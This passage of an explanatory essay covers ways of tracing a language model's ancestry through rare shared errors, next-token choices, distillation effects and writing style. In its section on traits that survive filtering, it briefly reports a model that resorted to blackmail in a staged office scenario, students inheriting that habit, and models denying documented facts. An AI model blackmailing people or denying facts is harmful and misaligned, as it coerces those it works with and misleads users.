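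Wrong labels could produce a similar result. Suppose one label in twenty is wrong and the leading models otherwise make independent errors 3% of the time. They would appear to be right about 92% of the time, with an error correlation of about 0.59, and would seem to err together about eight times as often as they would if all their errors were independent. The same assumptions predict a correlation of about 0.13 between leading and open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues found 0.07, so wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation. But as models improve, mistakes in the test could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

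*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Among twelve models answering commonsense questions, failures overlapped most among the weaker open-weight ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently the least similar to the others. Overlap was measured as the number of questions both models failed divided by the number at least one failed. Two models that each fail 60% of questions at random would score 0.43, and two that each fail 10% would score 0.05. The high overlap among weak models is therefore partly due to how often they fail.

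Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by ability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro and not with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they compared all answers, including correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5% of the questions and Opus 4.5 on 86.9%, so they must have shared correct answers on at least 77%. Two accurate models would have grouped together even if they shared no mistakes.

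If capable models do agree more when they err, an investigator needs more evidence to detect copying. The table shows about how many joint errors it would take, on average, for the evidence to favour copying by 100 to 1, if a copy took 30% of those errors from its source:

| Background rate | Joint errors needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 |
| 0.33 | 55 |
| 0.60 | 147 |
| 0.74 | 270 |

The highest background rate is the one predicted for two fairly accurate models on Helm. Accurate models also make fewer errors to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only about 29 of the 305 questions on Colombian law, so it could share at most about 29 errors with any other model. At a background rate of 0.6, that is far too few to show that one model copied the other.

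Harder tests would supply more errors, and questions without listed options would leave room for rarer ones.

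## Can unusual answers identify a model's ancestry when the truth is known?

The best way to find out is to test models whose ancestry is public. Many developers who post models on Hugging Face say which earlier model they started from. Researchers can compare the models' answers, decide which models seem related, and check their conclusions against what the developers say.

In tests where the models' ancestry is known, unusual answers have identified models with shared weights quite reliably, but the reliability depends heavily on the choice of questions. At the average error agreement on Helm, an investigator would need about 147 joint errors to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of copying. A handful of well-chosen questions can sometimes be enough to reach the same odds.

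### Misclassified images

Before researchers tried the idea on language models, they used shared errors to trace image classifiers, which are programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list. In *Are You Stealing My Model?*, Guan, Liang and He (2022) looked at which pictures a classifier treats as similar, because they expected a stolen copy to group pictures in much the same way as the original.

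Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proposed a much simpler test in *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024). The owner of a classifier finds a picture that the classifier mislabels, shows it to the suspect classifier, and flags the suspect if it gives the same wrong label. They called this the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

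They also proved when errors work better than random pictures. If the source has accuracy a, the suspect has accuracy b, and the two give different labels to a fraction d of all pictures, then among the pictures the source gets wrong they differ on at least

(d − (1 − b)) / (1 − a).

Suppose the source labels 90% of pictures correctly, the suspect labels 95% correctly, and their labels differ on 10%. When they differ on a picture that the source gets right, the suspect must be wrong, which happens on at most 5% of pictures. The remaining differences, which make up at least 5% of all pictures, must be among the 10% that the source gets wrong. So a picture that the source gets wrong has at least a 50% chance of getting different labels from the two models, compared with 10% for a random picture.

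On two public collections of copied and unrelated classifiers, this simple test generally did about as well as the best of the more complicated methods, and it beat them on a set of flower photographs. Godinot and colleagues took this partly as a sign that the collections were too easy and called for harder ones.

### How Stemma selects its questions

A language model can express the same answer in many different words, so its answers are harder to compare than labels. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) deals with this by using multiple-choice questions. Its program starts with 3,000 random questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. It gives the source model each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter. This reduces the effect of any preference for a particular letter.

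The program then keeps only the questions that pass four filters:

| Filter | Requirement | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The source's usual answer differs from the answer key | Right answers, which most models share |
| Stable | The source picks the same wrong option in at least three of the four orders | Answers that depend on the order of the options |
| Confident | The source's average margin for that option over its strongest rival is zero or more | Answers that a small change to the weights could alter |
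| Rare | An unrelated model picks that option in at most one of the four orders | Popular mistakes |

The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the wrong option's probability to that of the next most likely option. If the source model gives the wrong option a probability of 0.60 and the next option 0.20, the margin is about 1.1. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, the margin is only about 0.12, and further training could easily reverse their order.

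A question about the capital of Australia passes if the source answers Ballarat in all four orders, with a comfortable margin, and the unrelated model never does. If the source answered Sydney instead, the question would probably fail the rarity filter. The filter also removes some questions with a faulty answer key, because the unrelated model is likely to give the right answer too.

Finally, the program ranks the questions that remain by

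score = margin − 0.5 × background share.

The background share is the proportion of the unrelated model's four answers that match the source's. The program puts both quantities on a common scale before combining them, and limits the effect of extreme margins. The 40 questions with the highest scores become the source's fingerprint.

To test a suspect, the program asks it these 40 questions in all four orders, which gives 160 answers. The alignment score is the fraction of these that match the source's wrong answers, so a suspect that matches on 120 scores 0.75. If the program can't work out which option a reply chose, it counts the reply as a mismatch, so a model that often fails to follow the instructions will look less related than it is. To limit this, the program first tries six wordings of the request on 100 other questions and uses the one the model handles best.

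Building the fingerprint requires the source's probabilities, but testing the suspect requires only its ordinary text replies. A developer can therefore use the method to check whether someone else's service runs on the developer's model. An outsider can use it only if the source's weights are public or its operator reveals the probabilities.

Stemma is named after the family tree that manuscript editors draw. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare the questions to places in a text, the models to manuscripts, and the answers to variant readings. They liken tests that examine a model's wording to the study of handwriting and parchment. The comparison fits the filters well. The rarity filter excludes mistakes that two scribes might make independently, and the confidence filter favours mistakes that are likely to survive later copying. But Stemma measures what editors judge by reading.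 It also doesn't draw a tree, and its scores don't show which of two models came first.

### Random and selected questions compared

To illustrate the effect of selection, Zhang and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version, a direct descendant, and with Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model they classed as unrelated.

| Questions | Related model matches | Unrelated model matches |
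|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen at random | 32 | 21 |
| 40 chosen by Stemma | 39 | 10 |

The match probability, c + (1 − c)q, gives a rough idea of why the selected questions work better. Here c is the probability that a copy repeats the source's answer, and q is the background match rate. On random questions, the unrelated model matched 52.5% of the time and the related model 80%, which implies that c was about 0.58. On selected questions, q fell to 25% and c rose to about 0.97. Choosing rare answers should lower q, and choosing stable and confident answers should raise c.

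If these rates were exact and the questions independent, it would take about 28 random questions, on average, to favour copying by 100 to 1 when the suspect is a copy, but only about four selected questions. A mismatch on a selected question would also be strong evidence against copying, with a likelihood ratio of 0.03 rather than 0.42, because the related model hardly ever differs from the source on these questions. These figures are optimistic because they come from a single illustration, and the related model was only a lightly changed version of the source.

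### Results on 770 pairs

The main experiment used 56 public models in seven groups of eight. Each group has a pretrained model, its instruction-tuned version, and six other variants that the original company or other developers made by fine-tuning, merging, compression or training on a teacher's outputs. The models have 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues used the first two models in each group as sources and compared each of them with the other 55 models. This gave 770 pairs, 98 related and 672 unrelated.

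They summarise the results with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair will score higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. Stemma scored 0.967. The test detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%) when the cut-off was set so that at most 1% of unrelated pairs exceeded it.

Three of the seven groups came from Alibaba's Qwen series, so some unrelated pairs had similar designs and training. This makes the experiment harder and more useful, because it would have been easy to get a high score by comparing only models from different companies.

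A second experiment left the suspects' weights unchanged and varied the setup an operator might use. The variations included adding retrieved documents to the prompt, asking the model to reason step by step, making its choice of tokens more random, and telling it to imitate Stephen Hawking. Across 1,260 pairs, the AUC was 0.995 and the detection rate at 1% false positives was 93.5%. These scores were higher than in the main experiment, but nearly all the related suspects here were instruction-tuned models in their original form, without the merging and further training that altered many suspects in the main experiment. The higher scores therefore don't mean that these changes in setup make copying easier to detect.

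### How much the wrong answers contribute

Several filters act at once, so Stemma's overall result doesn't show that wrong answers are responsible for it. Zhang and colleagues also measured performance as they added the stages one after another, always with 40 questions:

| How the 40 questions were chosen | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| At random from the source's wrong answers | 0.844 | 43.9% |
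| At random from those that passed every filter | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| The highest-ranked | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Using only wrong answers roughly tripled the detection rate, adding about 30 of the 74 percentage points gained overall. The filters for stability, confidence and rarity added another 23, and ranking added 20.

For instruction-tuned sources, restricting the questions to wrong answers raised the number of related pairs detected from 11 to 27 out of 49. For pretrained sources, it raised the number only from 17 to 18, although the AUC improved from 0.761 to 0.812. Ranking made the biggest difference for pretrained sources, raising the number of pairs detected from 28 to 45.

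Zhang and colleagues never tested the other filters with right answers allowed back in. If rarity is what matters, a source's rare right answers should identify ancestry about as well as its rare mistakes. The results are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because every later stage used only wrong answers.

Detection also depends on the kind of question. Fingerprints built from two sets of commonsense questions detected 58.2% and 71.4% of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 85.7% for MMLU-Pro and 87.8% for MMLU. Using more than about 40 questions brought little improvement. A longer fingerprint has to include lower-ranked questions, which are less informative.

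A test built for a different purpose also shows that answers need to be both rare and stable. A dishonest reseller of access to other companies' models could supply a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks for this with short factual questions that have numerical answers. It looks for questions at the edge of the advertised model's knowledge that the model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong.

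In an experiment with four models, other models matched the reference model's answers to questions about common facts 78% to 96% of the time. On questions at the edge of its knowledge, the reference model repeated its earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. On still more obscure questions, the reference model repeated its earlier answers only 39% to 45% of the time. An answer that a model never repeats can't identify that model, even if the answer is extremely rare.

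Fang and colleagues' test detected all 155 model substitutions that would have saved a reseller money or effort. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials where the reseller supplied the right model, but with so few trials the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 17%. Detecting substitutions is easier than tracing ancestry, because an honest reseller supplies the same model rather than a modified descendant.

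### What a positive result is worth

Stemma has a 1% false positive rate, but the share of its positive results that are correct also depends on how many of the tested pairs are related. Suppose one pair in a hundred is related and an investigator tests 10,000 pairs. The test would detect about 88 of the 100 related pairs. It would also flag 1% of the 9,900 unrelated pairs, or 99. Only about 47% of the 187 positive results would be correct.

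A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.878/0.01, or about 88. The table shows what this does to different starting odds:

| Share of pairs that are related | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|
| 10 in 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 98 in 770, as in the experiment | 93% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

At this cut-off, Stemma is therefore better for checking an existing suspicion than for searching a large collection. The calculation treats all positive results alike, even though a score far above the cut-off should be stronger evidence than one just over it.

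The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. It allows six false alarms among the 672 unrelated pairs. If the pairs were independent, six false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of almost 2%. At 2%, only about 31% of positive results would be right when one pair in a hundred is related. But the pairs are not independent, because they come from seven families. If two families happened to share several unusual errors, many of the pairs between them could score highly.

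Zhang and colleagues also chose the 1% cut-off using the same pairs on which they report detection. That is a normal way to compare methods, but an investigator has to fix the cut-off before seeing the result. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a different test, based on the token counts that operators report with each reply, that made no mistakes on the pairs used to develop it. With the cut-off fixed, however, it could properly evaluate only half of a new set of pairs, and among those it detected only half of the related ones. Stemma may well do better, but it needs the same kind of trial. Investigators have to estimate its false positive rate by running it on unrelated models, whereas they can calculate the rate for some tests based on training order.

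### Identifying a family by its errors

Stemma tests whether two particular models are related. *ErrorTrace* (Zang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a program that learns the error patterns typical of each model family and uses them to assign a suspect model to one of those families.

The program identified the right family for 23 of 27 base models (85.18%) when the model being tested was not among those it had learned from. An earlier method identified seven fewer. The program also traced 34 models that developers had made by fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing some of the weights). This is good evidence that families have recognisable errors, though with only 27 base models the true accuracy could be from about 66% to 96%.

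ErrorTrace's accuracy, unlike Stemma's detection rate, measures how often the program assigns a model to the right family. That is useful if the model must belong to one of the known families. In a dispute, the suspected model may belong to none of them, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how often ErrorTrace would wrongly assign such a model to the accuser's family.

### Testing ancestry without wrong answers

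Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models the beginnings of sentences and compared the next token each model produced, which requires no right or wrong answers. The comparison relies on arbitrary choices, because they avoided prompts that nearly every model would continue in the same way, such as "To be or not to". One prompt they used was "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", which could reasonably continue with "manuscript", "document" or several other words.

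Their test measures how often the suspect chooses the same token as the possible parent and as each of several control models. It reports ancestry only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. To allow for the number of comparisons, the test sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and applies stricter limits to the smaller ones. With ten controls and an overall limit of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on.

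If there are several possible parents, the test picks the model that agrees most with the suspect. That model must be one of the possible parents, and its lead over all the others must be statistically significant.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections from Hugging Face with more than 600 models in total. The smaller collection had ten pretrained models and 100 models derived from them. The larger had 57 pretrained models, 383 derived ones and 148 with no known parent in the collection. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the test's positive verdicts were right (precision), and the test correctly traced 80% to 90% of the derived models (recall).

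More prompts improved recall but reduced precision:

| Prompts per model | Smaller collection: precision, recall | Larger collection: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100%, 81% | 95%, 56% |
| 1,000 | 99%, 86% | 94%, 68% |
| 2,000 | 98%, 89% | 92%, 77% |

More data can make the test less precise, because two unrelated models can be slightly but genuinely more alike than others. Suppose a suspect agrees with one model on 45% of prompts and with the next closest on 40%. A gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time with 500 prompts, but only about once in 22,000 times with 3,000. The additional prompts establish that the similarity is real, but not that copying caused it. A suspect always has some nearest neighbour, so an overall limit of 0.05 does not mean that only 5% of independent models would be falsely accused.

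The precision figures also don't show how often that would happen. On the larger collection, the results for 2,000 prompts imply about 295 right verdicts and 26 wrong ones. The share of models with no known parent that were wrongly assigned one could be anywhere from zero, if all 26 errors named the wrong parent for a derived model, to about one in six, if all 26 concerned models with no known parent.

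When Nikolić and colleagues named one possible parent in advance, precision was close to 100%. They made most of the false pairs by choosing a wrong parent at random, and the test would rarely pick that same parent. A real accuser usually names a suspect because the two models already seem alike, so precision would probably be lower in a dispute.

They also improved the prompts by generating 64 candidates for each one they needed and keeping the one on which the known models disagreed most. This reduced the average agreement between pretrained models in the larger collection from 33% to 6%. If a copy inherited three in ten of its source's choices and matched the rest at the average rate, the likelihood ratio for a match would rise from about 1.6 to 5.7. In practice, 500 of these prompts worked about as well as 3,000 ordinary ones. Since none of the prompts had a right answer, this is some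 of the best evidence that rare answers can reveal ancestry even when they aren't mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues compared Stemma with a version of this test, which scored an AUC of only 0.556 in their main experiment. The comparison is a little unfair because they used only the suspect's rate of agreement with the source and left out the control models. They also gave pretrained sources plain text but wrapped the prompts for most suspects in a chat format, which can change the next token a great deal. When every model received plain text, the AUC of the next-token test rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Stemma still detected more related pairs at a 1% false positive rate (89.8% against 81.6%). Stemma therefore seems better suited to comparing models through different interfaces, but the main experiment exaggerates its advantage when the interfaces match.

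### Choosing control models

The control models largely determine how well Nikolić and colleagues' test works. For their main results, they used every pretrained model in the collection as a control. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the smaller collection and below 10% on the larger.

The larger collection was affected more because its models were more varied. If a suspect and its supposed parent both specialise in computer code and all four controls are general models, the two will probably look related even if they aren't. Nikolić and colleagues therefore recommend controls with the same specialism.

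Controls can also be too closely related to the source. Among the pretrained models in the larger collection, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Sailor-0.5B chose the same token on 61% of ordinary prompts. Sailor's developers made it by training a Qwen1.5 model further, so it is not an independent control for that model. Another descendant of Qwen1.5 might agree with Sailor almost as much as with its own parent, and the test could miss its descent from Qwen1.5.

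But high agreement doesn't prove that a control is related. OpenAI's GPT-2 Large and a model of similar design that Nvidia trained separately agreed on 64% of prompts, slightly more than Qwen1.5 and Sailor did. An investigator who removed every control that resembled the source would lose the models that show how similar independent ones can be. It is better to exclude controls based on what their developers say about their origins.

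Those statements are not always available, so Nikolić and colleagues had to infer the parents of some models in the larger collection from names, descriptions or similar weights. Some apparent false positives might therefore be real but undocumented relationships.

Stemma seems much less sensitive to which unrelated model is used as the control. Replacing the default, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with Yi-1.5 or Gemma-2 lowered the AUC from 0.967 to 0.959 or 0.960, and using all three raised it to 0.973. This may be surprising, because a mistake that a single control avoids could still have a background rate as high as 95%.

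Stemma works with one control because it uses the control only to help choose the questions. The cut-off comes from the scores of the 672 unrelated pairs. Someone using Stemma in a real dispute would have to find comparable unrelated models and run them on the source's 40 questions to set a cut-off. The choice of controls would then matter as much as it does in the next-token test.

### Shared weights and shared teachers

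Stemma's results mainly concern weight derivation, because the models in each group descend from the same pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues count any two members of a group as related, including two versions that different people fine-tuned independently. A high score therefore suggests common ancestry but doesn't show that the suspect's developer started from the particular source model in the test.

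Six of the seven groups contain a model that its developer trained on a teacher's outputs, starting from the group's own weights. One example is a Mistral model trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. Zhang and colleagues counted it as related to Mistral and did not check whether it also repeated the DeepSeek model's mistakes. Their results don't show whether a student trained only on a teacher's outputs would repeat the teacher's mistakes.

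The models were also fairly small. Nikolić and colleagues tested no model larger than about 4 billion parameters, and Stemma's largest had 14 billion. A more capable model that answered 95% of the 3,000 questions correctly would leave only 150 wrong answers, even before the other filters were applied.

Both studies assume that the suspect's developer has not tried to evade the test, so the results may not hold for one who has.

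## Do errors and habits pass to a model trained only on another's outputs?

Stemma and the other tests of known ancestry mainly detected shared weights. A student that learned only from a teacher's text is harder to recognise. Experiments show that such a student picks up habits of wording and format, and sometimes broader traits. Few experiments have tested whether the student also repeats the teacher's rare wrong answers to questions that were not in its training text.

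### Why outputs transmit less than weights

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its source, so c, the probability that it repeats the source's answer, starts at 1 and can only fall with further training. For a student that starts from unrelated weights, c starts at 0, and any increase comes from training on the teacher's text.

The student's training text covers only the questions the developer asked the teacher. Suppose the teacher wrongly names Ballarat as the capital of Australia, but the developer never asks about capitals. A fine-tuned copy of the teacher would still have the weights that produced the mistake, but a student could learn it only indirectly, for instance if the teacher's answers on Australian history placed the federal parliament in Ballarat.

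Developers also often discard the teacher's wrong answers before training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described such a filter in its 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before its final answer. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones, which left about 600,000 examples. It added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other subjects, then trained smaller models on the whole set, starting from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. These students are useful for research because both their teacher and their starting models are public.

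Suppose a teacher model answers 10,000 questions and gets 8,500 right. A filter can remove all 1,500 wrong answers, but the other 8,500 still contain the teacher's usual phrases, order of steps and layout. DeepSeek's filter also removed a little of this style by dropping responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

Filtering therefore changes which similarities are worth looking for. If filtering lowers c for mistakes from 0.3 to 0.02, a shared mistake with a background rate of 0.02 has a likelihood ratio of about 2 instead of 15.7. An equally rare phrase that the filter doesn't remove would still have a ratio of 15.7.

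Some errors remain after a developer filters responses against an answer key. A response can reach the right answer through a faulty step, and a wrong answer will pass if the key contains the same mistake. Mistakes that match the key are poor evidence about the teacher, because both models could have got them from the key. Essays and many factual questions have no key, so a developer may leave errors in those answers.

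### Comparing students' mistakes with their teachers'

The obvious experiment would be to train several copies of one model, each on a different teacher's text, and then ask all of these students questions that were not in the training text. Researchers would count how often each student gave its own teacher's rare wrong answers and compare that with the background rate, which is how often the other students gave them. No published study appears to have done this with the natural mistakes of language models.

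The closest equivalent comes from particle physics. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies programs that identify what kind of particle produced a jet, the spray of debris from a collision. It compares each student trained with a teacher to the same student trained without one, which is the right control. In all 30 pairs, the student with a teacher repeated more of the teacher's mistakes. For some jets, the student without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes. Classifying jets is much simpler than writing text, so the result may not carry over.

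*Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations* (2019), an older study of language classifiers, supports the idea that outputs transmit fewer errors than a model's internal workings. It compares two students of one teacher on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. One student learned only from the probabilities the teacher gave to the answers, while the other also learned from the teacher's internal calculations.

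The teacher was right on 36,967 pairs of questions. The student with access to the teacher's internal calculations was right on 97.9% of these, and the other student on 95.7%. On the 3,463 pairs that the teacher got wrong, the student with internal access made more mistakes than the other student. Its extra mistakes can't be due to lower ability, since it did better on the other pairs. But because both students had the same teacher, the comparison doesn't show how many of the teacher's mistakes a student would make without learning from it.

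Students can also follow a teacher's method and still make their own errors. In an example from *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a student's steps closely matched the teacher's, but it wrote 37 instead of 33. In another, the student calculated 28 × 4 as 56. These are only two selected examples, but they show why an investigator who compared only final answers might miss that a student had learned from its teacher.

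### An error planted in the teacher

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to make an artificial mistake, which avoided the problem of finding natural ones. The task was to list a score for each of eight items, and they fine-tuned the teachers to stop after the seventh about a fifth of the time. Before distillation, the students did this in at most one of 808 samples.

After training on the teacher's text, the students made the error about as often as the teacher did, even on new prompts. One small Qwen model's error rate rose by 19.8 percentage points, and its teacher's rate was 19.4%. The rise was between 18.5 and 23.2 points in all eight pairings tested, two of which used a repeated item number as the error.

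Training on outputs can therefore transmit an error almost completely. But this error could appear in any answer, and the students were trained on the same task on which the teacher made it. A student would have far fewer chances to learn a mistake about one Australian city. A developer who counted the items in each list would also have removed the faulty examples.

Whether an error passes to the student also depends on the training method. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the training program uses the teacher's probabilities to correct them token by token. Li and colleagues tried two versions. The forward version trains the student towards the token the teacher would choose at each point. The reverse version adjusts only the tokens the student chose, making each more or less likely depending on how probable it was for the teacher. Within 42 training steps,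 the forward version raised the rate of the early-stopping error by 13 to 23 points on average, and the reverse version raised it by less than 0.05.

The reverse version has little effect on an error the student almost never makes, because the program can't reinforce something that doesn't appear. If p is the student's probability of making the error and q is the teacher's, a simplified calculation gives these initial pushes towards the error:

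- forward: 2(q − p)
- reverse: 2p(1 − p) × (the log-odds of q minus the log-odds of p).

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the forward push is about 0.4, roughly fifty times the reverse push of about 0.008. The formula correctly predicts which version transmits the error, but not how quickly. When Li and colleagues trained the small Qwen model five times longer with the reverse version, it acquired the error in three of eight runs. Students that already made the error on a few samples in a thousand acquired it within the original 42 steps.

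Errors that unrelated models almost never make are the best evidence of copying, but they are also the errors a student model picks up most slowly when it trains only on its teacher's outputs. A student that lacks its teacher's rare errors may therefore still have learned a great deal from it.

A student can learn to make errors without learning the teacher's exact wrong answer. When the planted error was a false identifier ten tokens long, students trained with the forward version learned to depart from the real identifiers but did not reproduce the teacher's false one, so an investigator counting matching wrong answers would have found none.

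The small Qwen students made the inherited error at the teacher's rate when the program sampled tokens randomly, but hardly ever when it always picked the most likely token. Always picking the most likely token makes answers repeatable, but here it would have hidden the copied error, so it is safer to sample many answers to each question.

### Traits that survive filtering

An experiment in July 2026 tested whether a trait can pass to a student model even after visible examples of it are removed from the training data. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. The experimenter collected its answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, removed the roughly 1,000 that showed any negative emotion, and trained a Qwen model on the rest.

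The student's average distress score was 0.68 out of 10, well above that of a student trained on Llama's answers. Removing about 2,000 answers lowered the score only to 0.63. Most of the student's distressed remarks were mild. In a separate check, removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma made no difference, so the student had probably not just learned to role-play as Gemma.

A second test in the same experiment measured something closer to copied errors. A Qwen model denied about 44% of a set of documented facts about subjects politically sensitive in China. A small Llama model denied about 1% of them before training and about 35% after training on Qwen's answers. Only four of the 20,000 prompts concerned these subjects, and a filter had removed those four.

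This is good evidence that false answers can pass to a student that never saw the teacher's answers to the same questions. But the experiment compared overall rates and did not check whether teacher and student denied the same facts. Models from other Chinese companies may well deny many of the same facts too, so a shared denial would not identify Qwen as the teacher. The false answers were also easy to correct. Adding 660 honest answers on Chinese subjects to the training text reduced the student's rate to about 5%.

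Whether a habit passed on also depended on the student model. Another Gemma model used blackmail nearly every time in a staged office scenario. Training on its answers raised the rate of blackmail in an Nvidia model from about 5% to 26%, but left a Qwen model at 0% to 1%.

A related effect, subliminal learning, depends on the two models starting with the same weights. In experiments that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a teacher model set up to favour owls wrote only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect did not generally appear when teacher and student came from different starting models. When they start with the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. Gemma and Qwen have different starting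 weights, so this probably doesn't explain how the distress passed between them.

### Recognising a teacher from its student's wording

Since filters leave most of a teacher's style in place, several groups have tried to identify teachers from style alone. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on text from one of five teachers. Comparing a student's text with each teacher's for similarity identified the teacher little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.52.

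Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old stone lighthouse" became determiner, adjective, noun, noun. They trained a classifier on the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' text, then applied it to the students' text. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table.) A classifier based on words was right 44% to 68% of the time, so using grammar improved accuracy only modestly.

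If such a classifier is right 60% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other candidates, its result is 6-to-1 evidence for the teacher it names over any one of the others. But like ErrorTrace, it always names one of its candidates, even if none of them taught the student.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by measuring how training had changed the student. For an answer by each candidate teacher, they calculated the student's average log-probability per token and subtracted the same figure for an earlier version of the student. This corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict, whoever its teacher was.

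They trained 19 students on text from three teachers, then tested them on a different set of questions with a fourth candidate teacher added. The method identified the right teacher every time. Without the subtraction, the student's log-probabilities never identified two of the three teachers. In one test, the method worked on a student trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers.

It also picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven R1-trained students in the main test. But when Rawat and colleagues scored only R1's final answers, without its working, accuracy fell to zero. Guessing would have been right about 10% of the time, so the final answers consistently pointed to the wrong teacher. The useful signs of R1 were in its long working, which a filter for correct final answers leaves largely intact. Some companies hide this working, so their customers can't train on it directly, and an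 investigator who can't see it either has little to compare.

The method also requires the suspect's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the suspect. Unusual instructions to the teacher can disguise its style. When the researchers had Llama answer in a specialised format, the method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. Adding samples of the students' own writing raised this to three.

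Rawat and colleagues also tested the method with the true teacher missing from the list of candidates. It wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases when they set the cut-off using only students of the other two teachers, but made no such errors when they set it using other students of the true teacher.

They found a more specific marker in the text of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which contains an unusual number of characters outside ASCII, the basic set of letters, digits and punctuation. They measured how much a student's training favoured o1's original text over a version with these characters replaced by codes. This preference was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students trained on o1's text and below 0.01 for eight of nine control models. The ninth, a Gemma model, reached 0.037, so testing only the other eight would have made the marker seem rarer than it is.

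### Students that still resemble their starting models

When a student starts from another developer's weights, those weights may influence its answers more than the teacher does. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each prompt, they took the top 20 candidates for the next token from a late stage of each model's calculations. They scored the similarity of two models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one.

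The known starting model ranked first among 33 candidates for one of five R1 students and second, behind a close relative, for the other four. R1 was not among the candidates, so these rankings don't show whether the students had also become more like their teacher.

Comparing two students that started from different models, Llama and Qwen, is more informative. Both learned from R1, but their similarity score was 0.24, barely above the average of 0.22 for models with no known connection, so by this measure sharing a teacher had almost no detectable effect.

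Wu and colleagues also looked for the teacher's influence directly, substituting DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1, for the teacher. The R1 student based on Llama gave V3's most common first token on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for Llama 3.1 8B. If 69% is the background rate, the matching formula gives a c of about 0.32. That would be substantial, but it comes from a single pair of models, and each match has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 because the background rate is so high.

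Another reason for caution is that Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which is not one of the R1 students, matched V3 on 86% of prompts, more than any of the students did. As a group, the students did not match V3 significantly more often than the other models (p = 0.13). Many of the prompts have one obvious right answer, so we should expect high agreement among capable models.

Shared training data had a much larger effect. Three pairs of models trained on identical data, but without shared weights, had an average similarity of 0.48. Three pairs of a fine-tuned model and its starting model averaged 0.39. Two models trained on the same data can therefore look more alike than a model and its fine-tuned version.

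### Popular ideas and distinctive style

Studies of how models write seem to conflict. Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that a classifier correctly identified, about 97% of the time, which of five chatbots had written a text. Much of the difference between the chatbots' texts remained even after another model rewrote or translated them. Other research finds that different models write much the same things.

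The Hechinger Report describes *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study in which Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per question from each model. When asked for a metaphor for time, the models overwhelmingly chose a river, though a few chose a weaver and one suggested a sculptor. The answers were also similar in sentence structure and even punctuation.

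Both findings can be true because a classifier can add up many small differences. Suppose a text involves 100 independent choices, such as whether to use a comma before "and". For each choice, one model takes the first option 60% of the time and another takes it 40%. On any one choice, two texts by the same model agree 52% of the time and two by different models agree 48%. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but a program that counted all 100 choices could identify the right model for about 98% of texts.

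A shared river is therefore almost no evidence of copying, but a shared pattern across hundreds of small choices may be strong evidence. The strength of a shared invented name could be anywhere between the two. When Jiang asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for stories about a colourful toad, it kept naming the toad Ziggy or Pip, even with the randomness turned up. Finding Ziggy in a suspected copy's stories would matter only if few unrelated models used the name.

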